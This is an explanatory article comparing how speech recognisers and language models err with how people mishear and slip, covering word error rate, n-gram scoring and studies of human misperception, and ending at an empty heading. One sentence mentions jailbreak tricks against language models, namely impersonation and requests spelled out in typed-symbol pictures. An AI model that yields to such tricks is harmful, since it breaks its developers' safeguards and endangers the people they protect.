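# How machine errors differ from human errors, from speech recognition to language models

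## What it means for errors to differ in kind

A speech recogniser is a computer system that turns recorded speech into text. Recognisers produce captions and transcribe dictation, and hospitals, probation services and police forces now use them to record what people say. Like human typists, they make errors, and some look strange on the page. *Using Natural-Language Knowledge Sources in Speech Recognition* (Moore, 1999) gives an example in which the speaker says "the father of the bride" and the recogniser writes "the father of the bribe".

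The sentence in Moore's example is spelled correctly and grammatical, but it makes no sense because bribes don't have fathers. A reader sees at once that the speaker must have said "bride", which differs by one consonant, and a listener unsure of the last word would probably have chosen "bride" for the same reason. The recogniser could not make this inference because its language model covered only three words at a time, and "of the bribe" is an ordinary three-word sequence.

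A language model gives the probability of a word given the words around it. In Moore's day, a speech recogniser combined a language model with a separate acoustic model, which relates sounds to words. Modern "end-to-end" recognisers do both jobs in a single model, trained on years' worth of recordings and transcripts. Large language models, the kind behind ChatGPT, can also converse and answer questions. They too sometimes produce fluent statements that no sensible person would make.

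Most people can guess fairly well where another person will make mistakes. Whether the same guesses work for a machine depends on the kinds of errors it makes, but the standard measure of a speech recogniser's quality does not distinguish between kinds of error.

### What the word error rate counts

To score a recogniser, a researcher lines up its output with a reference transcript that a person has made or checked, and counts the substituted words (S), the deleted words (D) and the inserted words (I). The word error rate, or WER, is the total of these over N, the number of words the speaker actually said:

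WER = (S + D + I) / N

Suppose the speaker said "the father of the bride spoke" and the recogniser wrote "the father of the bribe". One word is wrong and one is missing, so there are two errors in six words, an error rate of 33%. Because inserted words also count as errors, the rate can exceed 100%. *Hallucinations in Neural Automatic Speech Recognition* (Frieske and Shi, 2024) includes a case in which the speaker said "indeed ah" and the output was "indeed" with eleven stray syllables around it. That is one substitution and ten insertions against two spoken words, an error rate of 550%.

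The error rate is useful for tracking progress. *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors produced by an automatic speech recognition system* (Harrington, Wormald and Buckley, 2026) reports that good recognisers had rates of 20–30% in 2005, while the best on a popular public leaderboard now have rates of about 4.4%. The rate also shows which kinds of speech are hard to recognise. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives rough figures from 2023–4 of 1.4% for clearly read audiobooks, 5.8% for telephone calls between strangers and 25.5% for dinner parties recorded with distant microphones.

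Word error rate doesn't distinguish harmless errors from serious ones, as an example from Harrington and her co-authors shows. A speaser says "I was at home", and three faulty transcripts read "He was at home", "I was home" and "I was not at home". Each contains one error in four words, so each scores 25%, though the second is harmless and the third would destroy an alibi. *WER is Unaware* (Ellis, Joselowitz and colleagues, 2025) tested the point on conversations between doctors and patients. Two clinicians compared 298 patient utterances with the recognisers' versions and judged whether, and how much, the differences would have changed their understanding of the patient's condition. Word error rate tracked their judgements poorly. Automatic measures that compare meanings did somewhat better, but none was reliable. The clinicians' judgements were themselves a slightly imprecise standard,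 since their first labels agreed only 79% of the time, although most disagreements were over whether an error had no effect or a minimal one. Some errors are plainly serious, as in the paper's opening example, where one wrong word in five turns "there is some extra bleeding" into "there isn't some extra bleeding".

A phonetic error is a wrong word or phrase that sounds like what was said, as when "millimeter" comes out as "miller made her" in one of Frieske and Shi's examples. A hallucination, in speech recognition, is text that corresponds to no sound in the recording. *Lost in Transcription, Found in Distribution Shift* (Atwany, Waheed and colleagues, 2025) lists examples of both. One recogniser turned "hungry action hippos fruit" into "Humm reaction in hippos fruit?", a word error rate of 75%. Another turned "ripped ocean jumper" into "Thank you.", a rate of 100%. The rates are not far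 apart, but a reader who says the first output aloud can recover most of the original, while a reader of the second has no reason to suspect that anything is missing.

The average error rate over many recordings also doesn't show which recognisers hallucinate. Frieske and Shi trained one model on 360 hours of audiobooks, and four more on the same audiobooks plus some recordings paired with the wrong text, to encourage hallucination. On clean test recordings, the first model had a word error rate of 7.27%, and the other four had rates of 6.99%, 8.47%, 10.71% and 16.78%. Only the 16.78% stands out, and the 6.99% is slightly better than the first model's rate. Atwany and colleagues compared 20 recognisers and found that those with low error rates can still hallucinate dangerously, while those with high rates can hallucinate little.

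### How people go wrong

Researchers have classified human errors more carefully. *Categorization of Action Slips* (Norman, 1981) classifies slips, which are actions that the person did not intend, using roughly 1,000 incidents, 200 of them from Norman's own collection. In one slip, Norman himself was leading a conference discussion on the representation of knowledge when he said "reputation", paused, and said "representation". The two words begin and end alike and both are nouns, so the wrong sentence was as grammatical as the right one. The slip is very close in form to "bribe" for "bride", but Norman caught it almost immediately, as people do with many of their slips.

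The psychologist James Reason worked out a broader scheme, which his chapter *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error* illustrates with cases from medicine. A physician who means to write 0.5 milligrams but writes 5 has made a slip, an error in carrying out a correct plan. A nurse who forgets a dose and gives it late has had a lapse. In a mistake, the person correctly carries out a bad plan. Some mistakes come from rules, as when a physician uses the wrong formula to adjust an antibiotic for a patient with kidney trouble. Others come from missing knowledge, as when a junior doctor does not realise that such patients need an adjustment.

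Reason stresses that none of this is random. When attention, memory or knowledge runs short, the mind falls back on whatever is frequent, familiar and suited to the context. In about 40% of absent-minded slips, a strong habit intrudes. In 1982 a bus driver in Wales was driving a double-decker but took a route he normally drove in a single-decker. A railway bridge sheared off the top deck, killing six people. Some places also make errors more likely. British studies of trains that ran past red signals found that a small number of signals accounted for a very large share of the cases.

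People can build safeguards against errors that recur. Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, mention several, including double-entry bookkeeping and counting surgical instruments, and Reason's scheme helps explain why these two work. A person can omit an action while forming the plan, holding the intention in memory, carrying it out, or checking progress. Because omissions can arise at any of these stages, they should be the most common type of error, and they are. Counting the instruments catches the omission whichever stage failed, even if the surgeon suspects nothing.

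Double-entry bookkeeping catches slips but does little to catch mistakes. The bookkeeper records every transaction in two accounts, and the totals must agree, so a slip in one entry shows up unless the same slip happens in the other. But a bookkeeper who has misunderstood a tax rule will enter the wrong figure twice, and the books will balance. Auditors help catch these mistakes because they may not share the bookkeeper's misunderstanding. Copyeditors do the same for writers, and appeal courts for judges.

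Estévez-Almenzar, Baeza-Yates and Castillo (2025) warn that the phrase "human error" suggests a uniformity that hardly exists in real life. Anyone who claims that machines err differently from people therefore has to specify which human errors they mean.

### The case for a difference in kind

In a January 2025 essay in *IEEE Spectrum*, Schneier, a security technologist, and Sanders, a data scientist, argue that AI errors are set apart more by their weirdness than by how often they happen or how much harm they do. Human errors, in their account, cluster at the edge of what a person knows. Someone who gets one calculus problem wrong, for example, will probably get others wrong. People make more errors when they are tired or distracted. They also tend to admit ignorance in the areas where they make mistakes, so someone who is bad at calculus will often answer "I don't know".

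They argue that large language models lack all of these patterns. Their errors are scattered across subjects, and a model might be as likely to get a calculus question wrong as to propose that cabbages eat goats. A model sounds equally confident whether its answer is true or absurd. This matters most in work with many steps. Someone who wants help with a business problem may see that a model handles the factors behind a profitable product and still be unable to rule out that it will "forget what money is" at some step.

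Schneier and Sanders suggest two ways to deal with machine errors. Developers could train models to make more human-like errors, for instance by penalising unintelligible ones more heavily. Or people could devise new checks for the errors models already make. One such check, which human experts would not tolerate, is to ask a model the same question many times in slightly different words and combine the answers.

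The essay, which is about the language models of early 2025, relies on examples and offers no measurements to show that errors spread evenly over subjects. It also oversimplifies human error. Its account of people failing at the edge of their knowledge and admitting "I don't know" fits Reason's knowledge-based mistakes, but not slips, which happen mostly in familiar surroundings during well-practised tasks. The Welsh driver was an expert who knew the route and felt no doubt, yet he told the inquest that it "was not in my mind" that he was driving a double-decker. His error was still predictable, in that anyone who knew his usual bus and the height of the bridge could have seen the danger coming. The essay's case depends on machine errors being hard to foresee in that sense, which has to be established by measurement.

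Schneier and Sanders concede that some machine errors resemble human ones. A small change in the wording of a request can change a model's answer completely, but rewording an opinion poll can also change people's answers. Models lean towards words that were common in their training data, guessing "America" when the question concerns somewhere more exotic. Schneier and Sanders liken this to the human habit of giving the first answer that comes to mind, and it also sounds a lot like Reason's frequent and familiar default. Some models, like people, recall the beginning and end of a long document better than the middle. Some of the tricks that get models to break their developers' rules, such as pretending to be someone else, have long worked on people, but others, such as spelling out a dangerous request in pictures made of typed symbols, would fool nobody. People also occasionally make random,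 incomprehensible errors. Schneier and Sanders reply that such errors are rare, often point to a more serious problem, and tend to keep the people who make them out of decision-making positions. Their claim is then about the proportions of different kinds of error that people and machines make.

### Four questions to ask of an error

The contrast between human and machine errors is too broad to settle as a single question. It includes four narrower questions, which may well have different answers for the same machine.

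- What does the error look like? Harrington and colleagues sorted by hand the errors that one recogniser made on recordings of thirteen young men from Bradford and Leicester. About half of the substitutions made no sense where they stood, as when "British Gas, NPower" became "British cars and power". But 26.5% made sense, sounded like the words spoken and changed the meaning, as "I did look at that" did when it became "I didn't look at that". The judgements were partly subjective, as the three linguists acknowledge. Still, the odd errors are the ones a reader has a chance of noticing. They may cost more in trust: *Improving Model Safety by Targeted Error Correction* (2026), which calls errors that a person would rarely make "non-human", cites studies in which people reacted much more negatively to unnatural mistakes.

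- Where does it occur? If errors gather around hard words, tired speakers or noisy rooms, a checker knows where to look. In the same recordings the recogniser got "Bradford" right 12 times out of 16 and "Leicester" 8 times out of 13. Both names were evidently within its range, and Harrington and colleagues conclude that success with proper names is not necessarily predictable. The speakers did not say the names identically each time, however, so some of the variation may lie in the sound.

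- Does any sign of doubt come with it? The recordings contained 69 stretches of speech that the linguists could not reliably make out. The recogniser supplied words for 57 of them. It skipped the other 12 and left no mark to show that anything was missing. A human transcriber in the same position can write "unintelligible".

- Do other observers or models share it? A second opinion helps only where the second observer gets right what the first got wrong. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) compares committees of three people with Sonnet, a model from Anthropic, on the same items. The committees were right on 62.5% and Sonnet on 65.3%, which looks like a tie. Yet on 12.7% of the items only the people were right, and on 15.5% only Sonnet was. That leaves 22% on which both failed, whereas two observers with these accuracies and unrelated errors would both fail on about 13%.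 People and model therefore shared some of their blind spots. Sonnet and Google's model Gemini shared more: the correlation between their errors was 0.60, against 0.41 between people and a model, so on these items a person was the better check on either machine.

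## How a speech recogniser produces grammatical nonsense

The recognisers of Moore's day put together many possible sentences for each recording, scored them and wrote down the one that scored highest. A recogniser wrote "the father of the bribe" because it scored higher than "the father of the bride". The scoring method explains why the wrong sentence could score higher and why it was such fluent English.

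### Two models, one score

The score estimates the probability of a sequence of words, W, given the sound in the recording, A. Engineers get at it through Bayes' rule, a theorem for turning conditional probabilities around:

P(W | A) = P(A | W) × P(W) / P(A)

The upright bar means "given". P(A), the probability of the sound itself, is the same for every candidate, so it doesn't affect which one wins and the recogniser leaves it out. The task, as Moore sets it out, is then to find the W that maximises P(A | W) × P(W).

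The acoustic model supplies P(A | W), the probability that a person saying these words would produce this sound. The language model supplies P(W), the probability that anyone would say these words, without using the recording. It is used to choose between sentences that sound alike, such as Jurafsky and Martin's pair "I will be back soonish" and "I will be bassoon dish".

### Counting short runs of words

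A language model computes P(W) by multiplying the probabilities of each word given the words before it. Ideally it would take all the earlier words into account, but most long sentence openings are too rare for these probabilities to be estimated from counts. Jurafsky and Martin give the example "The water of Walden Pond is so beautifully" and say that even the whole web is too small to give good estimates for sequences of that length.

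An n-gram model gets round this by keeping only the last few words. A bigram model uses one previous word and a trigram model uses two, which makes a window of three words in all. The probabilities come from counting in a large body of text:

P(bride | of the) = count of "of the bride" / count of "of the"

Jurafsky and Martin analyse 9,332 sentences from people asking a computer about restaurants in Berkeley, California. The word "I" occurs 2,533 times and "want" follows it 827 times, so P(want | I) is 0.33. Multiplying the probabilities for each pair of adjacent words gives "I want English food" a probability of 0.000031 and "I want Chinese food" about 0.00019, six times as much. Both sentences are equally good English, and the difference in probability reflects what people in Berkeley wanted to eat. An n-gram model mixes facts about grammar with facts about the people who produced its text,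 and cannot separate them.

A model of this kind can also generate text if a program repeatedly draws the next word according to the model's probabilities. Jurafsky and Martin used a trigram model of Jane Austen's writing to generate a sentence that includes the words "with a smile of associating and now and then I bowed". Almost any three neighbouring words in the sentence could come from Austen, but the sentence as a whole has no coherent meaning.

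### The bride and the bribe

Suppose the recogniser has settled on "the father of the" and two candidates remain for the last word. The numbers that follow are invented. The speaker's consonant was slightly blurred, so the acoustic model gives the sound a probability of 0.006 if the word was "bribe" and 0.005 if it was "bride". The trigram model has only "of the" to go on. Both nouns follow those two words naturally ("the amount of the bribe" is Moore's example), so let each have a probability of 0.001:

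bribe: 0.006 × 0.001 = 0.000006

bride: 0.005 × 0.001 = 0.000005

"Bribe" wins by six to five. The word "father", which would settle the question for any English speaker, is one word outside the window, so it has no effect. Words after the noun could still have helped, since "the bride wore" is much more common than "the bribe wore", but the phrase ends at the noun.

Now widen the window by one word, so that the model uses "father of the". Let the probability be 0.002 for "bride" and 0.000001 for "bribe":

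bribe: 0.006 × 0.000001 = 0.000000006

bride: 0.005 × 0.002 = 0.00001

"Bride" now wins by more than 1,600 to one, although the sound still slightly favours "bribe".

The same arithmetic explains why recognition errors so often read well. The language model gives higher scores to text that is fluent over short stretches, and no part of the system scores the meaning of the whole sentence. The chosen transcription therefore tends to be fluent over short stretches, whether it is right or wrong.

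Engineers could not keep widening the window, because longer runs of words soon become too rare to count. Shakespeare's works contain 884,647 words, and their vocabulary of 29,066 allows about 7 × 10^17 different runs of four words, nearly all of which never occur. Jurafsky and Martin found that their four-word Shakespeare model had only six possible continuations after "It cannot be", and one of its sentences contained a string copied from *King John*. Moore's example is "place the rubidium in the container". The verb "place" makes "in the container" very likely, but "rubidium" is so rare that a model can learn almost nothing about what usually follows it.

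One common remedy is to "back off". When a run of words never occurred in the training text, the model drops the earliest word and tries the shorter run. But if the training text contained neither "father of the bride" nor "father of the bribe", the model drops "father", the word that makes "bride" more likely, and "bribe" becomes a plausible candidate again.

Another remedy was to add grammar, the main subject of Moore's paper. In 1994 his colleagues at SRI International, a research institute, added a component that favoured candidates made up of a few complete, meaningful phrases over those made up of many fragments. On spoken questions about air travel, it cut the word error rate of one of the best recognisers of the time from 2.5% to 2.1%. But grammar alone would not have caught the error in "the father of the bribe", because the phrase is grammatical. Moore notes that a purely grammatical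 model would give much the same score to a sentence about a boy eating a pizza and one about a pizza eating a boy.

### "Wreck a nice beach"

The field's best-known example of ambiguous sound is "recognize speech", which sounds very close to "wreck a nice beach" when said quickly and casually. Many speakers drop the "g" in "recognize", and the "p" in "speech" lacks the puff of air that follows a "p" at the start of an English word, so it sounds much like a "b".

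The phrase "wreck a nice beach" seems to have begun as a human error. The linguist Mark Liberman traces its history in *Wrecking a nice beach*, a 2014 post on the blog Language Log. Manfred Schroeder, who joined Bell Labs in 1954, worked on vocoders, devices that reduce speech to a few signals and rebuild it at the other end. According to a book by Dave Tompkins that Liberman quotes, Schroeder noticed that "how to recognize speech" came out of his vocoder sounding like "how to wreck a nice beach". Liberman thinks the beach came from Solzhenitsyn's novel *In the First Circle*, where prisoners work on speech coding and the narrator likens it to dismantling a seaside resort, shipping it in matchboxes and reassembling it. Liberman heard the phrase from Schroeder in 1975 or 1976 and is fairly certain that Schroeder coined it, but the earliest printed use found is in a 1973 paper by another researcher,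 N. Rex Dixon.

Dixon was discussing a plan to have recognisers search for long, distinctive words such as "recognize". He pointed out that "wreck a nice" would trigger the same detector, and that in many sentences only quite distant context could show which was right. The bride example is difficult for the same reason.

The phrase later became a standard way to explain what a language model is for. Microsoft's *Language Modeling for Speech Recognition* (2004) points out that people are much more likely to say "recognize speech", so a recogniser that uses this fact will usually be right. It will be wrong when someone is talking about a beach. Liberman's post began with a letter from a friend in Sardinia, where the authorities had paved the road to a quiet cove, chained off its car park and caused a traffic jam. The friend wrote that they had managed to wreck a nice beach. A recogniser relying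 on the general frequency of the two phrases would have transcribed that remark as a grammatical sentence about speech technology.

### When context gives little help

Chin-Hui Lee and I-Fan Chen tested how much of a classical recogniser's accuracy came from its language model. Liberman described the experiment in January 2013 in Language Log's *High-entropy speech recognition, automatic and otherwise*. They kept the acoustic model fixed and changed only the language model, testing on sentences from the *Wall Street Journal* restricted to the 5,000 most common words. The middle column of the table gives the perplexity, a measure of the remaining uncertainty about the next word. A perplexity of 58 means as much uncertainty as a choice among 58 equally likely words.

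| Language model | Perplexity | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Trigram (two previous words) | 58 | 5.1% |
| Bigram (one previous word) | 110 | 7.4% |
| Frequency of single words only | 742 | 32.8% |
| None (all words equally likely) | 4,987 | 69.2% |

Without a language model, the recogniser got more than two-thirds of the words wrong. Liberman compared this with a 1978 test by George Doddington and Barbara Hydrick, which he took as a sign of how well people can do. The words came one at a time from a list of over 26,000, so there was no context, and the error rate was 2.3%. If the trend in Lee and Chen's figures continued to a list of that size, the machine error rate would be 90.5%.

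The comparison is weaker than it looks. Isolated words are easier to recognise than running speech, and Liberman said that the projection was "not at all reliable". Another formula that fits the same four results about as well predicts an error rate of 163%. Rogier van Dalen, commenting on the post, suspected that a recogniser with no language model picks at random between words that sound identical, such as "do" and "due", which would inflate the 69.2%. He also guessed that people would get at least 10% of words wrong, and perhaps 30%, if they heard the words cut out of continuous speech. Liberman agreed that people often do quite badly on such fragments.

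In the discussion, Vincent Vanhoucke pointed out that working systems depart from Bayes' rule by raising P(W) to a power, typically between 12 and 16, before multiplying. He took this to mean that engineers trusted the language model 12 to 16 times more than the acoustic model. Part of the reason is that the two models produce numbers on very different scales. The extra weight would not have corrected the error in the bride example, because two equal probabilities stay equal when raised to the same power.

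Lee himself thought that acoustic models were too weak, and some errors that Liberman collected a few months later support this view. In Language Log's *What use electrolytic pickling?* he went through Google's automatic captions for a lecture by the historian Donald Kagan. "What is a liberal education" had become "what use electrolytic pickling", and "repository of learning" had become "repulsive tory of learning". Electrolytic pickling is a real way of treating metal, so the two words occur together in print. But they sound nothing like "a liberal education", and readers who tried the clips before seeing the answers transcribed nearly all of them correctly. Liberman blamed acoustic models that tolerated large departures from the expected sound. Engineers had built in this tolerance to handle different voices and rooms, but it meant that the recogniser could choose a likely phrase that hardly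 matched the recording.

The bribe and the pickling are therefore different failures. In the bribe example, the sound fitted both phrases almost equally well and the language model failed to favour the right one, whereas in the pickling example the sound should have ruled the phrase out. A voicemail that Liberman received in 2019, described in Language Log's *Sleepless in Samsung?*, shows the same kind of failure as the pickling. The caller was recruiting for a sleep study and gave a web address containing "sleepless in philly". Google's transcript gave the address as www.samsung.com, although it got the same words right when the caller repeated the address two sentences later.

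### What longer context has changed

The three-word window in this account is now obsolete. Neural language models can use far more of the preceding text than any n-gram model could. They also place words in a mathematical space where those used in similar contexts lie close together, so text about the mother of the groom also helps the model predict text about the father of the bride. End-to-end recognisers no longer use the simple product of two scores.

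N-gram models are still used as add-ons to end-to-end recognisers. These recognisers are biased towards the kind of speech they were trained on, and an n-gram model of the new subject matter can correct this with little extra computation. In *NGPU-LM*, Bataev, Andrusenko and colleagues (2025) added one that counted runs of up to ten word fragments, and one recogniser's error rate on spoken commands fell from 22.47% to 20.36%.

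Longer context helps with cases like the bride, though not every time. *HearInContext* (Gao, Tian and Suo, 2026) tested recognisers on words that sound the same. In its example, someone asks to add "flour" or "flower" to a shopping list after a conversation about either baking or a gift of a rose. The recording is identical, and the conversation never mentions either word. On the English test items, one current recogniser, Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, wrote the right word 44% of the time without the conversation, 74% with it, and 91% when the conversation included the word itself. The speech was synthetic. Further training raised the 74% to 85%, so the remaining gap may not last.

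Recognisers have moved on from n-grams but still favour frequent words. Otter, a transcription company, told Tech Brew (2025) that its recogniser had probably been writing "Covid" for unclear sounds because people had said the word so often in recent years. Recognisers also still make errors that sound right but make no sense. *Dependable Voice Command for Multi-UAV Swarms Using Small Language Models* (2026), a paper on controlling drones by voice, reports that the recogniser in its tests turned the command "show feed" into "Sophie" and "drone two" into "drone tool".

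Some recent errors do not fit the classical account. In 2025 YouTube's captions for a speech by Donald Trump rendered "Pulitzer Prize" as "Pulit suprise". Liberman points out in Language Log's *Eggcorn of the month* (2025) that even an old bigram model would have got this right, because "Prize" so often follows "Pulitzer". He suspects that the system assembles its text from fragments of words and sometimes chooses them badly, but Google has not explained the error. Unlike classical recognisers, which could write only words from their vocabulary, end-to-end recognisers can produce non-words, and some can also write whole sentences that nobody spoke.

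## How people mishear

People also hear words that nobody spoke. In a slip of the ear, a person mishears something that the speaker said correctly. In an example from Tang and Nevins's *Measuring segmental and lexical trends in a corpus of naturalistic speech misperception*, the speaker says "doll" and the listener hears "dog". If the speaker had meant "doll" but said "dog", that would have been a slip of the tongue, like Norman's "reputation".

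Experiments show that people often hear the word they expect. But people also mishear sensible remarks as nonsense, and they don't always notice. So although "the father of the bribe" may suggest that people's mistakes tend to make sense and machines' mistakes tend not to, people make both kinds.

### Collecting slips of the ear

Linguists collect everyday mishearings by writing them down and asking others to do the same. Zinny Bond published about 900, mostly in American English, from her own conversations and those of students, friends and colleagues. William Labov gave his collectors printed cards and gathered about 870 between 1984 and 2000. About 60% of those date from 1986 to 1988, when he was sending frequent reminders. Andrew Nevins asked 24 Harvard students to report five to ten mishearings a week and collected 2,857. *Naturalistic Speech Misperception* (Tang, 2015) combines these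 three collections with two smaller ones into a corpus of about 5,000. In one case "Have you applied?" became "Are you blind?", and in another "I've walked a long way today" became "I've put on a lot of weight".

These collections contain only the slips that somebody noticed, remembered and wrote down, so they favour memorable ones. A listener who hears an implausible word may silently replace it with a plausible one, leaving nothing to report. Catherine Browman, who made one of the smaller collections, suspected that people rarely report mishearing little words such as "of". When three people noted slips of the tongue from the same recording, their lists agreed poorly, and Tang expects the same of slips of the ear. The corpus therefore shows what kinds of slips occur, but not how common each kind is.

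Laboratory collections avoid some of these problems. For the *English Consistent Confusion Corpus*, Marxer, Barker and colleagues played single words in noise, asked listeners to write down what they heard, and kept the recordings. The 212 listeners gave over 300,000 responses. The corpus contains more than 9,000 of the noisy recordings, and for over 3,000 of them a significant number of listeners misheard the word in the same way. *A new corpus of 'slips of the ear' in English* (2017), an announcement from the University of the Basque Country, gives examples. Some listeners lost part of a word ("wooden" became "wood") or swapped a sound ("ten" became "pen"). Others seem to have built pieces of the noise into the word, hearing "purse" as "permitted". In a few cases the two words have almost nothing in common, as when several people heard "modern" as "suggest".

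### When context overrides the sound

In *Mishearing as a Side Effect of Rational Language Comprehension in Noise*, Van Os, Kray and Demberg (2021) tested whether a sentence can make people hear a word that nobody said, which tests of single words cannot show. In their account, listeners weigh how well each word fits the sound against how likely it is in the sentence, as a classical recogniser does. In loud noise, many words fit the sound about equally well, so listeners choose the one most likely in the sentence. They may then hear "He buys the bar" as "He buys the car".

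The researchers built German sentences around pairs of words that differ in one sound, such as *Liege* (a lounger) and *Liebe* (love). In one sentence a hotel pool had only one free lounger left, and in another Paul married his great love. They swapped the last words to make misleading versions, in which the pool had one free love left and Paul married his great lounger.

The 87 participants, native German speakers aged 18 to 68, each heard 60 sentences online, half of them misleading. A third of the sentences played in quiet, a third with café babble as loud as the last word, and a third with babble 5 decibels louder than the last word. The screen showed each sentence without its last word. Participants typed the word they had heard and rated their confidence from 1 to 4.

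People relied more on context when the speech was harder to hear. When the last word fitted the sentence, they rarely confused it with its partner, even in noise. When the sentence was misleading, most people still got the word right in quiet, but in noise they tended to report the partner, which fitted. For pairs that differed in a consonant, the odds estimated with the paper's statistical model were about 9 to 1 in favour of the spoken word in quiet, but about 15 to 1 in favour of its partner when the babble was as loud as the speech. Vowels are longer and easier to hear through noise, and for pairs that differed in a vowel, the odds in the same babble were only about 3 to 1 in favour of the partner.

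The exact figures are somewhat uncertain because the paper's counts add up to 6,480 answers, but 87 people hearing 60 sentences each would have given 5,220.

The evidence that older listeners misheard substantially more is weaker than Van Os and colleagues suggest. In their model, age had no significant overall effect on the misleading sentences. The only age effect was that the advantage of vowels over consonants was smaller for older listeners. The researchers had also excluded seven older participants who did badly in quiet.

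Confidence averaged 3.5 for correct answers, 3.0 for the partner word and 1.8 for other wrong answers. People who heard the partner word were nearly as sure as people who heard correctly. Unlike earlier studies, this one did not find that older listeners were especially sure of such errors. In the louder noise, confidence in these errors fell with age.

Failes and Sommers (2022) found a clearer age difference in an experiment with an older group. *Using Eye-Tracking to Investigate an Activation-Based Account of False Hearing* compared 23 people aged 18 to 29 with 19 people aged 66 to 81. Participants heard sentences such as "She put the toys in the fox", with noise over the last word, and clicked on one of four pictures, including a fox and a box. Although they knew that some sentences would mislead them, both groups chose the expected word ("box" in this example) in more than half of the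 misleading sentences. The odds of this error were about four times higher for the older group, and the odds of making it with full confidence were about ten times higher.

An eye-tracker showed that, before the last word, both groups looked more and more at the picture that the sentence predicted. After the word, the younger people began to look away from that picture and towards the correct one, while the older people looked at the predicted picture even more. Failes and Sommers conclude that older people are less able to suppress an expected word. Hearing may also play a part, because the older group did worse on neutral sentences too, even with milder noise. Van Os and colleagues prefer to explain such errors as sensible guesses by people with more experience of language and less reliable hearing.

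### When people hear nonsense

Both experiments used sentences in which the expected word sounded almost exactly like the spoken one. But Tang reports that the linguist Celce-Murcia, who added to an early German collection of everyday mishearings in 1980, found that the misheard versions tended to be grammatical but wrong for the context. The same is true of "the father of the bribe". Labov judged which factors had encouraged each mishearing in his collection and which had worked against it. Sound was the main factor encouraging them, and poor fit with the situation was the main factor against them, so many of his listeners had misheard in spite of the context.

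Unlike recognisers, listeners don't seem to favour common words when they mishear. Tang and Nevins compared the word spoken with the word heard in 2,171 pairs. The word heard was more common in 1,072 pairs and less common in 1,099.

Even in the German experiment, context did not explain all the errors. When participants gave neither of the paired words, about two-thirds of their answers did not fit the sentence, although the wrong answers included some blanks. The participants may have realised that the sentences were unreliable and paid more attention to the sound.

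An eggcorn is a misheard word or phrase that a person adopts and keeps using, such as "for all intensive purposes" in place of "for all intents and purposes". Rehrig and Ferreira, in *Good-enough for all intensive purposes*, analysed 396 eggcorns from an online database. Of these, 58% differed from the original by one sound and another 31% by two. The meanings were mostly far apart, with an average relatedness of 0.23 on a scale where 1 means synonymous, but they tended to be closer when the sounds matched less well.

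The phrases in the collection sound close to the originals partly because nobody would list an eggcorn that sounded nothing like the original. Their low relatedness is more informative. People keep using these phrases without correcting themselves, and the error usually shows only when they write the phrase down.

Misheard song lyrics are called mondegreens. Sylvia Wright coined the word in 1954, having heard "laid him on the green" in a Scottish ballad as "Lady Mondegreen". Beck, Kardatzki and Ethofer (2014), in *Mondegreens and Soramimi as a Method to Induce Misperceptions of Speech Content*, played 23 German speakers clips of songs that radio stations had chosen as easy to mishear, then showed them the wrong lyrics and played the clips again. Participants reported hearing the wrong words, at least slightly, in 42.6% of the German clips. In 33.5% of the English clips, they reported hearing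 the suggested German words. The best-known example is "Agathe Bauer", a woman's name, for "I got the power". The funnier participants found the wrong lyrics, the more strongly they heard them. Because people were reporting what they heard after seeing the wrong lyrics, these figures show how open hearing is to suggestion, not how often people mishear songs.

*´Kriech nicht da rein´* (2023), a study of misheard German lyrics, found that listeners reported hearing an unexpected number of words that do not exist, perhaps because they expect songs to contain invented words.

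The claim that people err towards sense therefore holds mainly where a sentence strongly predicts one word and the speaker says another that sounds much like it. A recogniser with enough context can make the same error for the same reason, and about a quarter of the substitutions that Harrington and colleagues counted made sense and sounded right. The overall share of people's mishearings that make sense is unknown. The everyday collections miss many sensible mishearings because nobody notices them, and the experiments used sentences likely to produce them.

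### Noticing and repairing

Listeners do not always accept what they first hear. Someone who hears "the father of the bribe" can notice that it makes no sense, then think again or ask.

This check is far from perfect. *Multiple Solutions to the Same Problem*, a paper on how older people with impaired hearing understand sentences, describes how people "hear" the missing "to" in "The mother gave the candle the daughter". It also mentions the "Moses illusion", in which listeners who are asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark often answer "two", although the ark was Noah's. People expect what they hear to be plausible, so they often take in some of the words and infer the rest. This saves effort and usually works, but it also causes them to miss some nonsense.

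When listeners do notice a problem, they can ask the speaker to fix it, which linguists call repair. *Universal Principles in the Repair of Communication Problems* (Dingemanse, Roberts and colleagues, 2015) examined 48.5 hours of informal conversation in 12 languages and found 2,053 requests for repair, about one every 1.4 minutes. These covered problems of understanding as well as hearing. In every language people used the same three methods: signalling trouble in general ("Huh?"), asking about one part ("Who?"), or offering a guess for the speaker to confirm ("She had a boy?"). They tended to be as specific as they could, which saves the speaker work. The estimated chance of a "Huh?" type of request was 39% in ordinary conditions and 78% when there had been noise. The speaker can also learn from a request like "Who?" which part the listener caught.

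Someone reading a transcript usually can't ask the speaker what they meant, but can reread the sentence. In *SPACER*, Upadhye, Li and Futrell (2025) tested how well readers correct wrong words this way, using 1,056 utterances from Switchboard, a collection of recorded telephone conversations. In 576 of them, the speaker had said a word and then replaced it. For example, one speaker describing retired people who wanted to avoid both Florida's heat and the northeast's cold said "the heat of the northeast", then changed "heat" to "cold". The researchers removed the speaker's correction and asked readers to replace any word that seemed wrong.

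Readers changed a word in 34.7% of their 5,808 responses. The rate was 45% when the speaker had made a correction and 22% when the speaker had not, so more than half the time readers left alone a sentence that its speaker had wanted to change. Some of their changes were to a different word from the one the speaker had corrected. One reader fixed "retirees people" but left the wrong word "heat" in place. Readers also agreed only weakly with one another about what needed correcting. Not all of the original words were clear errors. One speaker had changed "east coast" to "northeast coast", and no reader could have known that "east" was not what the speaker wanted.

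The errors in this test were slips of the tongue, and the readers had unlimited time but no tone of voice or pauses to help them. Still, the results suggest which wrong words people catch. Upadhye and colleagues found that readers were more likely to make a correction when the intended word was much more predictable than the wrong one, and when the two sounded alike. Speakers were more likely to correct themselves when the wrong word differed greatly from the alternatives in sound and meaning, which would have made it hardest for a listener to work out the right one.

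Readers are good at correcting "bribe" to "bride" because the right word is both more likely and close in sound. The recogniser that turned "ripped ocean jumper" into "Thank you." made an error that is much harder for readers to correct, because the output is plausible and sounds nothing like the original. The speaker, who might have objected, never sees the output.

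## The same telephone calls transcribed by people and by a machine

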